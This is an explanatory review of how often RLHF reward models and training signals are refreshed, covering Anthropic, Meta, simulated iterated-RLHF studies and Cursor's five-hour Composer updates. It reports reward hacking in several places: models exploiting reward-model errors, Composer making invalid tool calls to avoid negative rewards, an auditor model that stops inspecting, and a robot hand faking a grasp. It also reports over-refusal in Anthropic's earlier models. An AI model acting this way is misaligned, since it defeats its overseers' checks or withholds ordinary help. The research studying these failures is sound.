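Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL that the developers allow, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Letting K grow faster than log M risks overoptimisation. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between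 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In the main test, the square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in the best gain, while a straight line in M explained 57%.

If constants are ignored, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, only doubles the safe KL, from 6.4 to 12.6, and raises the achievable gain by about 40%. (These KL values are not comparable with the 106 above, because the experiments used best-of-n sampling and a similar reweighting method.) All the comparisons were of the starting model's answers, and the theory assumes that developers choose the pairs in advance. The small benefit of extra comparisons under those conditions favours spending some of the human work on the new model's answers instead.

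### Weekly batches at Anthropic and Meta

Two companies published detailed accounts of refreshing reward models with human judgements. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its models roughly weekly for about five weeks. Crowdworkers chatted with the latest models and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. The researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models on all of them, and then trained new language models. Because RLHF tends to make a model's answers less varied, they gave the crowdworkers several versions at once.

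The researchers refreshed the reward models because they became less reliable at high scores, where they had seen few examples. The researchers had tested this by splitting their comparisons in half, training a reward model on each half, and training a language model against only one of the two. The reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the language model was exploiting errors specific to that reward model.

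The project also produced a clear case of drift. At an earlier stage, many of the models gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to optimising too heavily for harmlessness. Crowdworkers testing for harm had been asked to pick the worse reply, so the data contained few examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request, and models could easily score well by refusing or deflecting. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly fixed the problem, and the researchers planned to collect a different kind of comparison to correct it more fully.

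To measure the gain from refreshing, Bai and colleagues trained two models with identical settings and equal amounts of data. The first used about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the initial model. The second used about 15,000 of those, 15,000 comparisons of answers selected by best-of-n sampling, and 15,000 from the weekly updates. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. The experiment shows that comparing better answers improves the model more than comparing additional answers of the original quality. It does not isolate the effect of the weekly schedule, because a third of the second model's data came from best-of-n sampling, which needed no weekly refresh.

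Meta used a similar process on a larger scale for the chat version of *Llama 2* (2023). Its annotators produced about 1.4 million comparisons of answers in 14 weekly batches. The developers warned that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" when it has not been trained on the new model's answers, so they collected new comparisons using the latest versions before each round of tuning. The human work limited the pace, because each batch of comparisons took a week, while the reinforcement-learning stage for the largest model took between 18 and 37 hours (200 to 400 iterations of about 330 seconds each).

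Meta trained five successive versions of a language model with RLHF, restarting from the base model each time. The third was trained only on answers from the second, and it became worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta then included the best answers from all earlier versions in later rounds and reports that this solved the problem, but gives no figures. Annotators also compared answers from the new and previous versions while producing the next batch of annotations, which checked for such losses at no extra cost.

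Meta's own reward models scored the chatbot above ChatGPT in more than half of comparisons on both helpfulness and safety from the third version onwards. Meta acknowledged that these models might be biased towards its own chatbot, so it also used GPT-4 as a judge, which chose the final version more than 60% of the time. People, however, preferred the largest Llama 2 model to ChatGPT in 36% of comparisons on a separate set of about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, and called 31.5% a tie. All these figures reflect the whole training programme, including larger datasets and better methods, so they do not show how much the refreshed reward models contributed.

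The developers also looked for overoptimisation by scoring answers with a second reward model trained on public data. They found no sign that their main reward models had diverged from human preferences and suggested the repeated updates might have helped.

Later reports describe the same cycle with other sources of feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) covers 15 generations of a social chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed between July 2024 and April 2025, or about one generation every three weeks. Its reward models estimated how much users would engage with the chatbot. The developers then compared new versions with a baseline in seven-day trials on real users, and seven of the eight newly deployed models raised engagement. The share of replies that violated instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over the project. The trials let the developers check new versions without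 relying on the reward models, but delayed any correction that depended on the results by a week. They also measured engagement, which can rise even when a chatbot serves its users badly.

Some developers still keep the judge fixed throughout a round. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a study of multilingual training, the second round used a frozen judge trained on about 263,000 examples. To guard against its errors, the developers had the judge score each answer in both positions of a pair, gave the shortest answer a bonus if it was good enough, and used a KL penalty to discourage movement away from the model that began the round. That model came from an earlier round, so the penalty limited only the changes made in the second round. Anthropic and Meta had instead gone back to their starting models each round.

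### Four rounds with a simulated judge

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether the starting point of each round matters, along with two other choices. They used AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and tools for simulating human feedback. As in Gao and colleagues' work, a large reward model stood in for people. This model had 7 billion parameters. The language model being trained had 410 million, and the reward models used to train it had 70 million or 160 million.

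In each of four rounds:

1. The latest language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the simulated judge picked the better one.
2. A new reward model trained on the comparisons.
3. The language model trained for 6,000 steps against the reward model, with a small KL penalty.

The researchers measured the true score every 300 steps on 2,000 instructions that the model had not trained on. They repeated almost every set-up eight times with different random seeds.

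| Choice | Options compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, all rounds together, or an equal sample from each round | All rounds together worked best |
| Reward model | Latest only, mean score of all rounds' models, lowest of their scores, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Start of each round | Previous round's final model, a blend of that model and its own starting point, or the base model | The base model was the most robust |

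In the first round, the true score collapsed to below the base model's once the KL passed about 200. By the fourth round, all three ways of handling the preference data avoided this collapse when each round restarted from the base model. Keeping all the comparisons gave the highest true scores, especially at KL values between 50 and 200. Sampling equally from every round was slightly better than using only the latest comparisons.

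The amount of data probably explains much of this result. By the fourth round, the reward model that kept the data from every round had 4,000 comparisons, while the others had 1,000. Wolf and colleagues also link the advantage to the earlier finding that more data reduces overoptimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, although the two studies used different models and settings.

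Combining reward models from different rounds worked less well than keeping all the data. With 70-million-parameter reward models, the combinations did about as well as the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, using the mean or the lowest score worked much better and came close to keeping all the data by the fourth round. Both methods require every reward model to score every answer, which slows training and uses more memory.

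The model each round started from had the largest effect. When each round continued from the previous round's final model, the language model overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. An otherwise identical set-up that restarted from the base model improved every round. Runs with the blended starting point also improved steadily on average, but those that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

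Restarting works well because it keeps the human judgements but discards the language model's accumulated drift, so the next round can train against a better reward model without first undoing habits learned from a worse one. In terms of Models A and B, the language model's drift returns to zero every round, though errors in the reward model remain. Continuing from the previous model also lets the KL build up and makes the model's answers less varied, which leaves later rounds with fewer alternatives to reinforce. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) similarly avoids further fine-tuning of the previous round's language model or reward model, to limit overfitting from repeated training on the same data.

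Restarting also discards useful changes, so each round must relearn them, and the model can change only as much as one round allows. Wolf and colleagues suggest that blending might match or overtake restarting with more rounds or larger reward models, since it improved considerably with the larger ones.

These results also test the refresh formula of Gao and colleagues, which assumes that each round continues from the last. The set-up closest to that assumption did worst. This does not disprove the formula, because each round here ran for a fixed 6,000 steps, which could take the model well past the peak. When a round ends past the peak, the next one starts from a damaged model. Continuing from the previous model may be safer if developers stop each round early, which Wolf and colleagues stress for anyone who does not restart from the base model.

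Most methods improved little after the third round. By then the reward models agreed fairly closely with the simulated judge, so there was less error left to correct. Some overoptimisation persisted after four rounds in every set-up, though it was only partly visible in the average scores. When the researchers compared the full range of scores from the reward model and the judge, the two still diverged at high KL.

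### When refreshing reinforces an error

A refreshed reward model learns from the current language model's outputs, so the language model indirectly influences how it will be scored later. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show that a reward model too small to represent people's preferences fully must make some errors, and that its training examples help determine which ones. Ordinary training ignores the language model's influence on the reward model and optimises only for the current scores. The resulting data can then strengthen the errors that the language model is exploiting.

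In one experiment, a simple program searched a ten-dimensional space for the point of highest quality. After every 15 steps of the program's training, the reward model received five new samples with exact quality scores and trained on the latest 50 samples. Despite these frequent, accurate updates, the program first moved towards the best point and then drifted away from it. In further tests, such failures were especially likely with small reward models, and larger ones could do substantially better.

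The researchers' remedy lowers the reward for outputs that the reward model currently overrates. Doing this exactly requires knowing the outputs' true quality, so they also tried a practical estimate based on how an answer's score changed when the reward model was last updated. If the score fell, the answer was probably overrated and may still be. They tested both versions on a language model with 1 billion parameters, using another language model to judge the answers. Excluding ties, the version with access to the true preferences beat ordinary iterated RLHF in 63% of comparisons. The practical version had a small advantage, winning 55%, and nearly half of its comparisons were ties.

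### What a simulated judge leaves out

The simulated judges in these studies respond immediately. Wolf and colleagues could run four rounds in about 35 hours on a single chip, whereas Anthropic's updates took about five weeks. In the simulation, training also pauses while the judge labels the language model's answers. If a company keeps training while people compare a batch of answers, their comparisons describe an older version of the model by the time they take effect.

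The quality of human judgement also changes as the models improve. The reward model from the end of Anthropic's project predicted crowdworkers' choices correctly 74% of the time for answers from the initial model, 70% for answers selected by best-of-n sampling and 67% for answers from the weekly updates. Bai and colleagues attributed the decline to the difficulty of telling good answers apart. Llama 2's annotators reported the same difficulty, and marked a growing share of pairs as nearly equal in later batches. On such pairs, Meta's helpfulness reward model was right only 55% of the time, compared with 81% when annotators considered one answer significantly better. A gold model, by contrast, always picks the answer with the higher score, however small the difference, and its labels are not affected by fatigue.

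People's standards can also shift. Anthropic's group of crowdworkers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues thought the workers' quality had probably improved, which complicates comparisons between early and late models. They also suggested that crowdworkers who had become used to better models might have judged the older ones differently. Similarly, the ratings people gave the virtual dog for one step depended on what they had seen it do before.

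Keeping all the old comparisons worked best with a simulated judge whose preferences never changed. The case for keeping them could be weaker with human judges, whose standards may shift, because a reward model trained on every batch might learn a mixture of current and outdated standards. Random mistakes are less worrying than a change in standards shared by most annotators, because they tend to cancel out over many comparisons. Aouad and colleagues found much the same relationship between data and true reward after randomly changing about a third of their labels.

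As in Model A, refreshing the reward model cannot remove a judge's consistent bias. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't.

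## Experiments that varied how often the training signal was refreshed

The refresh formula of Gao and colleagues implies that developers gain by updating a reward model more often, but the researchers did not test this. Several studies from 2026 address the question, and in some of them more frequent updating had no effect or made training worse. In all of them, the refreshed signal came from a program, an AI model or human ratings collected beforehand. Nobody judged outputs during training, so the results don't account for the cost and delay of human work.

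### Rewards that change before the models adapt

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained two copies of a language model with 7 billion parameters on programming problems. One copy, the solver, either writes code or declines to answer. The other, the auditor, reads the code and either writes one test meant to expose a bug or declines. A program runs the benchmark's tests and the auditor's test on the code. The researchers assign each outcome a value from a fixed table.

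| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct code, no flag from the auditor | 1.0 |
| Wrong code, caught by the auditor | 0.5 |
| Solver declines | 0.1 |
| Correct code, wrongly flagged | −0.3 |
| Wrong code, not caught | −1.0 |

These values stay the same throughout. Each round, an outer controller chooses one of eight sets of rewards for training the two models. For example, one set rewards the auditor more for catching bugs, and another penalises false alarms more heavily. In the standard schedule, the solver trains for 75 steps under the chosen set, and then the auditor trains for 75. The controller measures the average value of the outcomes on held-out problems and uses it to choose the next set. The feedback comes from rules, with no human or AI judge.

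The researchers tested how often the controller should act by comparing 40 rounds of 150 steps per model, 80 rounds of 75, and 160 rounds of 38. Each schedule gave each model about 6,000 steps. The 40-round schedule ended with the best result on held-out problems, and the 160-round schedule stayed at lower values during training.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the fastest schedule switched rewards before the models had adapted to them. Suppose a model closes 1% of the remaining gap to its new behaviour at every step (an invented figure). It would complete 32% of the change after 38 steps, 53% after 75 and 78% after 150. A measurement after 38 steps would mostly reflect the earlier rewards, so the controller would attribute the result to the wrong set of rewards.

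The controller's memory may also have affected the results. It discounts each past result by 10% a round, so its effective memory is about ten rounds. If the researchers kept that setting for all three schedules, ten rounds covered 1,500 steps per model in the slowest schedule but only 380 in the fastest. They ran each schedule once and tested none slower than the 40-round one, so the best interval could be longer still.

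Never changing the rewards also failed. In a run that kept the controller's default set throughout, the average value on held-out problems stayed negative. Midway through, the auditor was declining to write a test 99.7% of the time. A simplified version of its incentives shows how this can happen. Let p be the share of the solver's answers that are correct. If the auditor gains c for catching an error, loses f for a false alarm and pays a for each inspection, its expected gain from inspecting is

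(1 − p)c − pf − a

With c = f = 1 and a = 0.1, the auditor earns more by inspecting than by declining only while fewer than 45% of answers are correct. Rewards that work early in training can therefore stop working as the solver improves. Above 45%, training pushes the auditor to stop inspecting, and the solver's remaining errors go uncaught.

This may not be the whole explanation. At the end of that run, about 60% of the solver's outputs on held-out problems were still wrong answers. The default rewards also made declining safe, since the auditor lost nothing by declining to test faulty code but lost 2 points for an invalid test. Agarwal and colleagues propose, but have not tested, sending a random share of unflagged answers to an outside judge and penalising the auditor for errors the judge finds.

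With the controller active, the share of wrong answers on held-out problems fell from 62% to 29%, partly because the solver learned to decline when it was likely to fail. The evidence that the controller found the best rewards is weaker. Over 80 rounds it used each set of rewards between 8 and 11 times, close to what random choice would produce, and its final estimates of the sets' values differed by less than 0.02. Some of the benefit may have come from varying the rewards alone.

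The researchers also paired solvers and auditors saved at different points in training. The final solver scored 0.176 with the untrained auditor, 0.286 with the auditor from round 22 and 0.213 with the auditor from the end. Chance may explain the difference between the last two scores, but an auditor more than 50 rounds out of date was evidently still useful. This does not show that developers could safely stop updating the auditor, because the solver did not spend those rounds training against the old version and so had no chance to learn its weaknesses.

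### Labels that describe an older version of the model

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) measures how far out of date training labels can become. The researchers trained a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role called the observer, which is meant to help people detect problems such as lying and reward hacking. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the labels from the original model's replies.

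Half of the labels were behaviour predictions, such as how the model would begin its answer to a question. Haiku was instructed to write predictions that fitted at least four of five sampled replies. The other half were oversight labels, which described a single reply, such as whether it followed the user's formatting request.

The observer and the ordinary assistant share the same weights, so training the observer also changes the assistant. The researchers added training to hold the assistant close to its original behaviour, and its scores on standard tests changed fairly little. They then generated new replies to 120 of the training prompts and checked the old labels against them, making 3,000 judgements. Only 70% of the behaviour predictions and 34% of the oversight labels still applied. The median reply length also fell, from 178 to 140 words on the behaviour-prediction prompts and from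 462 to 314 on the oversight prompts.

These percentages probably exaggerate the drift. The researchers did not repeat the check with new replies from the unchanged model, and a label written about one reply may not fit another from the same model. About 15% of the oversight labels were also wrong from the start, because they contained a quotation from a reply other than the one they described. The gap between 70% and 34% may therefore reflect how specific the labels were more than how much the behaviour changed.

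The observer also remained accurate. The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of the behaviour it is looking for than to a randomly chosen case without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The observer averaged 0.907 on transcripts from the original assistant and 0.899 on transcripts from the changed one. The outdated labels could have reduced accuracy by somewhat more than this 0.008 drop, because the changed assistant was easier to monitor. Every other method improved on the new transcripts, including a separate AI model that only read the text, which rose from 0.828 to 0.848.

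The loss may have been small partly because the assistant's wording changed more than the behaviours the observer was monitoring. In one test, irrelevant information, such as a bet that would send money to a good or bad cause, biased the model's numerical estimates. The bias kept the same direction in 102 of the 111 cases the researchers could compare. They suggest that labels from the current assistant might help the observer, but they did not try this.

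Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested refreshed labels in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict how likely a given edit to a prompt was to change its answer. To produce the labels, software sampled the model's own answers to the original and edited prompts and recorded whether they differed. Because training alters the model, labels measured at the start could become wrong, so in some runs the researchers remeasured a sample of them at regular intervals and replaced the old values.

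The experiments used two kinds of training. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce a worked answer that included its own sampled responses. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward for accurate predictions. When the labels were never refreshed, the AUROC was 0.731 for supervised training and 0.700 for reinforcement learning. The table shows the results with refreshed labels.

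| Training | Steps between refreshes | 100 examples per refresh | Larger refresh* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 30 | 0.724 | Timed out |
| Supervised | 62 | 0.723 | 0.718 |
| Supervised | 125 | 0.719 | 0.725 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6 | 0.621 | 0.506 |
| Reinforcement learning | 12 | 0.577 | 0.538 |
| Reinforcement learning | 23 | 0.665 | 0.518 |

*1,000 examples in supervised training and 500 in reinforcement learning.

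In supervised training, refreshing added 25% to 60% to the running time, and the AUROC declined slightly, by about as much as it varies between runs. The squared error of the predictions, a secondary measure, also fell slightly, which is an improvement. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model's responses had changed too little after about 250 steps for the new labels to differ meaningfully from the old ones.

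When the researchers trained the model to give only the probability, without the worked answer, the results were more erratic. Refreshing every 30 steps raised the AUROC from 0.667 to 0.678 or 0.693, while refreshing every 125 steps lowered it. The improvement is not convincing, because the same format averaged 0.708 over five runs without refreshing.

The reinforcement-learning results are harder to explain. Every refresh lowered the AUROC, and the larger refreshes brought it close to chance. Frequency had no consistent effect, since refreshing 100 examples every 6 steps did better than refreshing them every 12. If the model had barely changed, accurate new labels should have closely matched the old ones and done little harm. Zeng and colleagues do not explain the drop. The new labels might have been noisier, or they might have upset the balance between edits that change the answer and edits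 that do not. On a broader set of tests, the run that refreshed 100 examples every 23 steps did about as well as one without refreshing, so the harm may not extend beyond the trained task.

### When the model supplies its own samples and reference

Training can become unstable even with accurate feedback in every round if the current model determines too much of the next round. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study this mathematically in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. In their setup, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred answers more likely while penalising movement away from a reference model. After each round, developers may use the new model to generate the next pairs, and may also make it the new reference.

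Three settings control the process. The reference weight α runs from 0, where the original reference stays in place, to 1, where the latest model replaces it every round. The sampling share λ is the fraction of compared answers that come from the latest model, with the rest coming from a fixed source. The update strength β is larger when the penalty for moving away from the reference is weaker. If the current model gives answer i with probability π(i), the next probability is proportional to

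π(i)^α × π_ref(i)^(1−α) × exp(β·w(i))

Here π_ref is the original reference, and w(i) is the chance that people prefer answer i to one drawn from the current mix of samples. The study varies how much of the training set-up is renewed at each update, not the time between updates.

Chen and colleagues prove that the process settles at a single outcome from any starting point if

α + (βλ/2)·‖A‖ < 1

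where ‖A‖ measures how strongly the preferences differ from coin tosses. They also describe two ways in which training can go wrong when α, β or λ is too large.

One is oscillation, which can occur when preferences form a cycle. Suppose people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3 and answer 3 to answer 1, each with probability 0.5 + a. Cycles like this can arise when people judge different pairs by different qualities. With an original reference and a fixed source that give all three answers equally often, the model keeps oscillating instead of settling if

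α² + (aβλ)²/3 > 1

For example, suppose a = 0.2, so that people choose the favoured answer 70% of the time, with α = 1, λ = 1 and β = 2. The model starts by giving answer 1 with probability 40% and each of the others with 30%. Answer 3 does best against this mix because it beats answer 1, the most common answer. After one round, answer 3 rises to 31.2%, answer 2 falls to 28.8% and answer 1 stays at about 40%. As answer 3 becomes common, answer 2 starts to gain, and later answer 1 gains again. Near an even mix, the cycle takes about 28 rounds, and each round moves the model about 2.6% further from it.

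The table applies the oscillation condition to other settings with the same preferences.

| Reference weight α | Sampling share λ | Update strength β | α² + (aβλ)²/3 | Starting near an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.30 | Settles |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 0.86 | Settles slowly |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4 | 1.02 | Oscillates |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.86 | Settles slowly |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.05 | Oscillates |
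| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.01 | Oscillates |

Taking half of the samples from a fixed source restores stability when α is 0.9. When α is 1, both this change and a gentler update only slow the growth of the swings. Stability in this example therefore requires keeping some weight on the original reference.

The other failure is collapse, in which the model gives almost the same answer every time. It can occur when people's preferences form a clear ranking. For example, suppose there are two answers, people prefer the first 70% of the time, β = 2, and the original reference is evenly split. Each round, the log odds of the first answer become α times their previous value plus 0.4. The model settles at giving the first answer 60% of the time with α = 0, 69% with α = 0.5, and 98% with α = 0.9. With α = 1, the log odds grow without limit, and a model that starts from an even split gives the first answer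 98% of the time after 10 rounds and 99.97% after 20.

Collapse is less of a problem if developers want only the most popular answer. It matters when the 30% who prefer the other answer have a legitimate need, or when later training depends on variety. The result may also explain why restarting from the base model was the most robust choice in Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment, since keeping the original starting point plays a similar role to setting α to zero.

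Chen and colleagues simulated the process on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated AI responses on several qualities. They did not collect new ratings or train a language model. Larger values of α and of β times λ increased both oscillation and collapse. The preferences formed a cycle in only 118 cases and a clear ranking in 4,924, even though the researchers chose the quality for each comparison at random, which makes cycles more likely. Collapse therefore looks like the more common risk.

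### How stale training samples can be

Many developers now accept some staleness because waiting for fresh samples wastes computing power. In ordinary reinforcement learning, all the chips may have to wait for the longest answer in a batch. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, some chips generate answers while others update the model, so an answer may come from a version several updates old. The experiments described here mostly use tasks where a program can check the answer, so the grading stays up to date even when the samples are old.

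Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, studied how much staleness training can tolerate. (GRPO is a common reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same question.) They trained language models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, varying the number of updates before the answer-generating copy received new weights. They also varied the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. When staleness was too high, the reward suddenly collapsed.

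Doubling the interval between synchronisations roughly halved the largest learning rate at which training remained stable. Whether a sample is too old therefore depends on the size of the updates as well as their number, since ten small updates may move the model less than one large update. This is another reason to set refresh intervals by how far the model has moved, as with the KL limit for reward models.

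Among the runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates before the collapse. A developer who lowers the learning rate and sees the reward keep rising may therefore have only delayed the failure. Song and colleagues recommend checking a combination of settings over the full planned length of training.

Small lags can be almost harmless. *DORA* (2026), which describes an asynchronous training system, analyzes about 365,000 responses from a system that allowed a lag of up to three versions. Responses that were one version old were as good as fresh ones when the researchers compared problems of equal difficulty. Without that adjustment they seemed worse, because harder problems tend to need longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when the weights change. The median lagged response was 47% longer than the median fresh one.

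The researchers estimated the maximum penalty for a three-version lag at 0.34%, by multiplying the model's improvement per step (0.113%) by three. That calculation counts only the improvement that older versions lack. It doesn't include the instability that Song and colleagues observed, and responses of equal quality may not be equally useful for training.

*Stale but Stable* (2026) compares lags of one and eight. Training methods usually limit how much a single update can change the probability of an answer. With a fixed limit, updates became more fragile as the lag grew. Adapting the limit to the lag gave better results when the lag was high.

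The source of a lag also matters. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while the model generates an answer from the lag that builds up while the answer waits to be used. A long answer can span several updates even if the trainer uses it immediately, so a strict limit on total lag could disproportionately discard long answers. In the paper's experiments, limiting the lag could make the model improve faster. Models also learned better on six mathematics benchmarks with the paper's method for controlling staleness than with unfiltered asynchronous training, and the method kept the speed advantage of asynchronous training.

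### When a refresh is worthwhile

How much it helps to replace an old measurement depends on how far the behaviour has changed and how noisy the new measurement is. Suppose software estimates how often an edit changes a model's answer by trying the edit ten times. If the true rate is near 50%, the estimate will typically be wrong by about 16 percentage points. The table shows the typical error after the true rate has changed, assuming ten trials each for the old and new estimates.

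| Movement since the old estimate | Keep the old estimate | Replace it | Average the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 17 points | 16 points | 11 points |
| 30 points | 34 points | 16 points | 19 points |

When the rate has moved only slightly, replacing the estimate achieves almost nothing, and averaging is much better because it uses twice as much data. Replacement is best only when the rate has moved by more than about 22 points. This fits Zeng and colleagues' supervised results, where the behaviour had barely changed, and the advantage of keeping old comparisons in Wolf and colleagues' simulated experiment. It does not explain why refreshing did so much damage in reinforcement learning.

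A new measurement also has to reflect the model's response to the last change. In the solver and auditor experiment, measuring more often gave the controller more data but probably made each result less informative, because the models had less time to adapt between measurements. Using more held-out problems would reduce the random error in each result, but the models would still need more training to adapt.

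Chen and colleagues' model has neither problem, since its preference data are exact and each round computes the full response to them. Training in this model goes wrong when the updates are too strong or the current AI has too much influence over the next round. New comparisons show developers how people judge the current answers, whereas a new reference makes the next round start from the changes made so far. Developers can therefore refresh the comparisons often while keeping the original reference, provided the updates are not too strong.

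Before refreshing the training signal, developers can relabel a small random sample to check whether a refresh is needed. They should also relabel new outputs from the unchanged model to separate drift from ordinary variation between replies. The introspective-oversight study did not include this control. If behaviour drifts too far before developers can collect enough judgements to measure it, refreshing more often will not help, and they would need to make smaller updates or pause training while they collect more.

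## Cursor's coding model, updated from user behaviour every five hours

Programmers use Cursor to write software with AI models. (It became Grok Build at the end of November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.) One of those models, Composer, reads files, edits code and runs commands at a user's request. In March 2026 Cursor's engineers described how they train Composer on its users' reactions and release a new version as often as every five hours, more than 30 times the rate of Anthropic's weekly updates in 2022.

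Most of Composer's training still happens in simulated coding sessions. The engineers added live data because users are much harder to simulate than their computers.

### From a user's reaction to a new version

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle with five steps:

1. The Cursor app records how people respond to the current version of Composer, which yields billions of tokens of interactions.
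2. Data pipelines turn those responses into rewards.
3. Training software adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. The team runs the new version through its test suites, in case it has become worse in some unexpected way.
5. If the results are good, the team deploys the new version, and its users supply the data for the next cycle.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, and users typically react to a suggested edit within an hour. If a new version has a flaw that shows up in users' reactions, the first correction can go live about five hours after that version was released. That correction may be weak, because the signal is noisy and the team needs large batches of data to see any progress.

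The feedback in this loop is implicit in what users do next, rather than coming from people who grade answers. Cursor has not published Composer's reward, but in *Continually improving our agent harness*, its engineers Heule and Katz describe how they judge the agent when they test two variants on real users. They measure a "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's code that remains in the user's project after fixed intervals. They also have a language model read users' replies for signs of satisfaction. Moving on to the next feature suggests that the user was satisfied, and pasting in an error report suggests the opposite.

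Cursor first trained on live behaviour with Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

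0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets more reward by making no suggestion whenever p is below 25%. The model that Cursor trained this way, with a more complicated reward, made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the reduction was mainly in suggestions that users didn't want.

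### Why the team wants fresh data

Tab's training relies on a standard formula for the direction in which to change the weights:

gradient of average reward = average of [reward × gradient of log π(a|s)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the model makes suggestion a when the user's code is in state s. The average must use suggestions from the current model. After an update, the stored suggestions come from the previous model, so the team must release the new model to users before updating it again. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

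Jackson and colleagues give a similar reason for Composer's five-hour cycle, which keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. They argue that older data would make a noisy training problem even harder and increase the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Outdated reward models carry the same risk, because nobody has judged the newest behaviour.

Cursor is less strict in simulation, where it trains asynchronously. To keep the lag small, it sends new weights at every training step to the machines that run simulated sessions, sometimes in the middle of a session (Cursor Research Team, *Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

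Part of the difference is that simulated feedback is more precise. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies computing infrastructure for the training, explained that a model can try the same task 16 or 128 times in simulation so the results can be compared, but gets only one attempt with a live user. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said live training is inefficient because it needs very large steps and leaves chips idle for long periods. He also said it cannot create a model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give feedback on it.

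### What the tests measured

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With live training, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these results itself, without giving sample sizes, margins of error or the length of the test. The first two measures resemble the signals that a reward based on user behaviour would contain. Their improvement shows that the training worked as designed, but is weaker evidence that the code improved in ways the reward didn't measure.

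The tests before each release are a partly separate check. They include CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from coding sessions by the company's own engineers. Jain writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company replaces the tasks every few months and measures efficiency and interaction quality as well as correctness. Jain also acknowledges that such tests miss some problems that experiments on live users catch, such as output that an automatic grader marks as correct but that feels worse to a programmer.

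Frequent releases can also hide a gradual decline if the team compares each version only with its predecessor. Suppose some useful behaviour becomes 1% rarer with every update and the test ignores changes smaller than 2%. Every version would pass, but after a week of five-hour cycles the behaviour would be 29% rarer. The team could detect the decline by also comparing each version with a fixed older one.

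### Two ways of avoiding a bad score

Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which flaws in Composer's live reward caused it to drift. In one, the flaw involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. The data pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward.

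This could happen without any reward for broken calls. When a genuine attempt failed, training made that kind of attempt less likely, which made other behaviour more likely. A broken call caused no update, so nothing pushed its probability back down. Collecting more reactions or collecting them faster would not have helped while the pipeline discarded the relevant examples. The engineers fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples, but they do not explain how they noticed it. A month later, Heule and Katz described alerts that compare tool error rates with a normal level for each tool and model, which is a natural way to catch this kind of drift.

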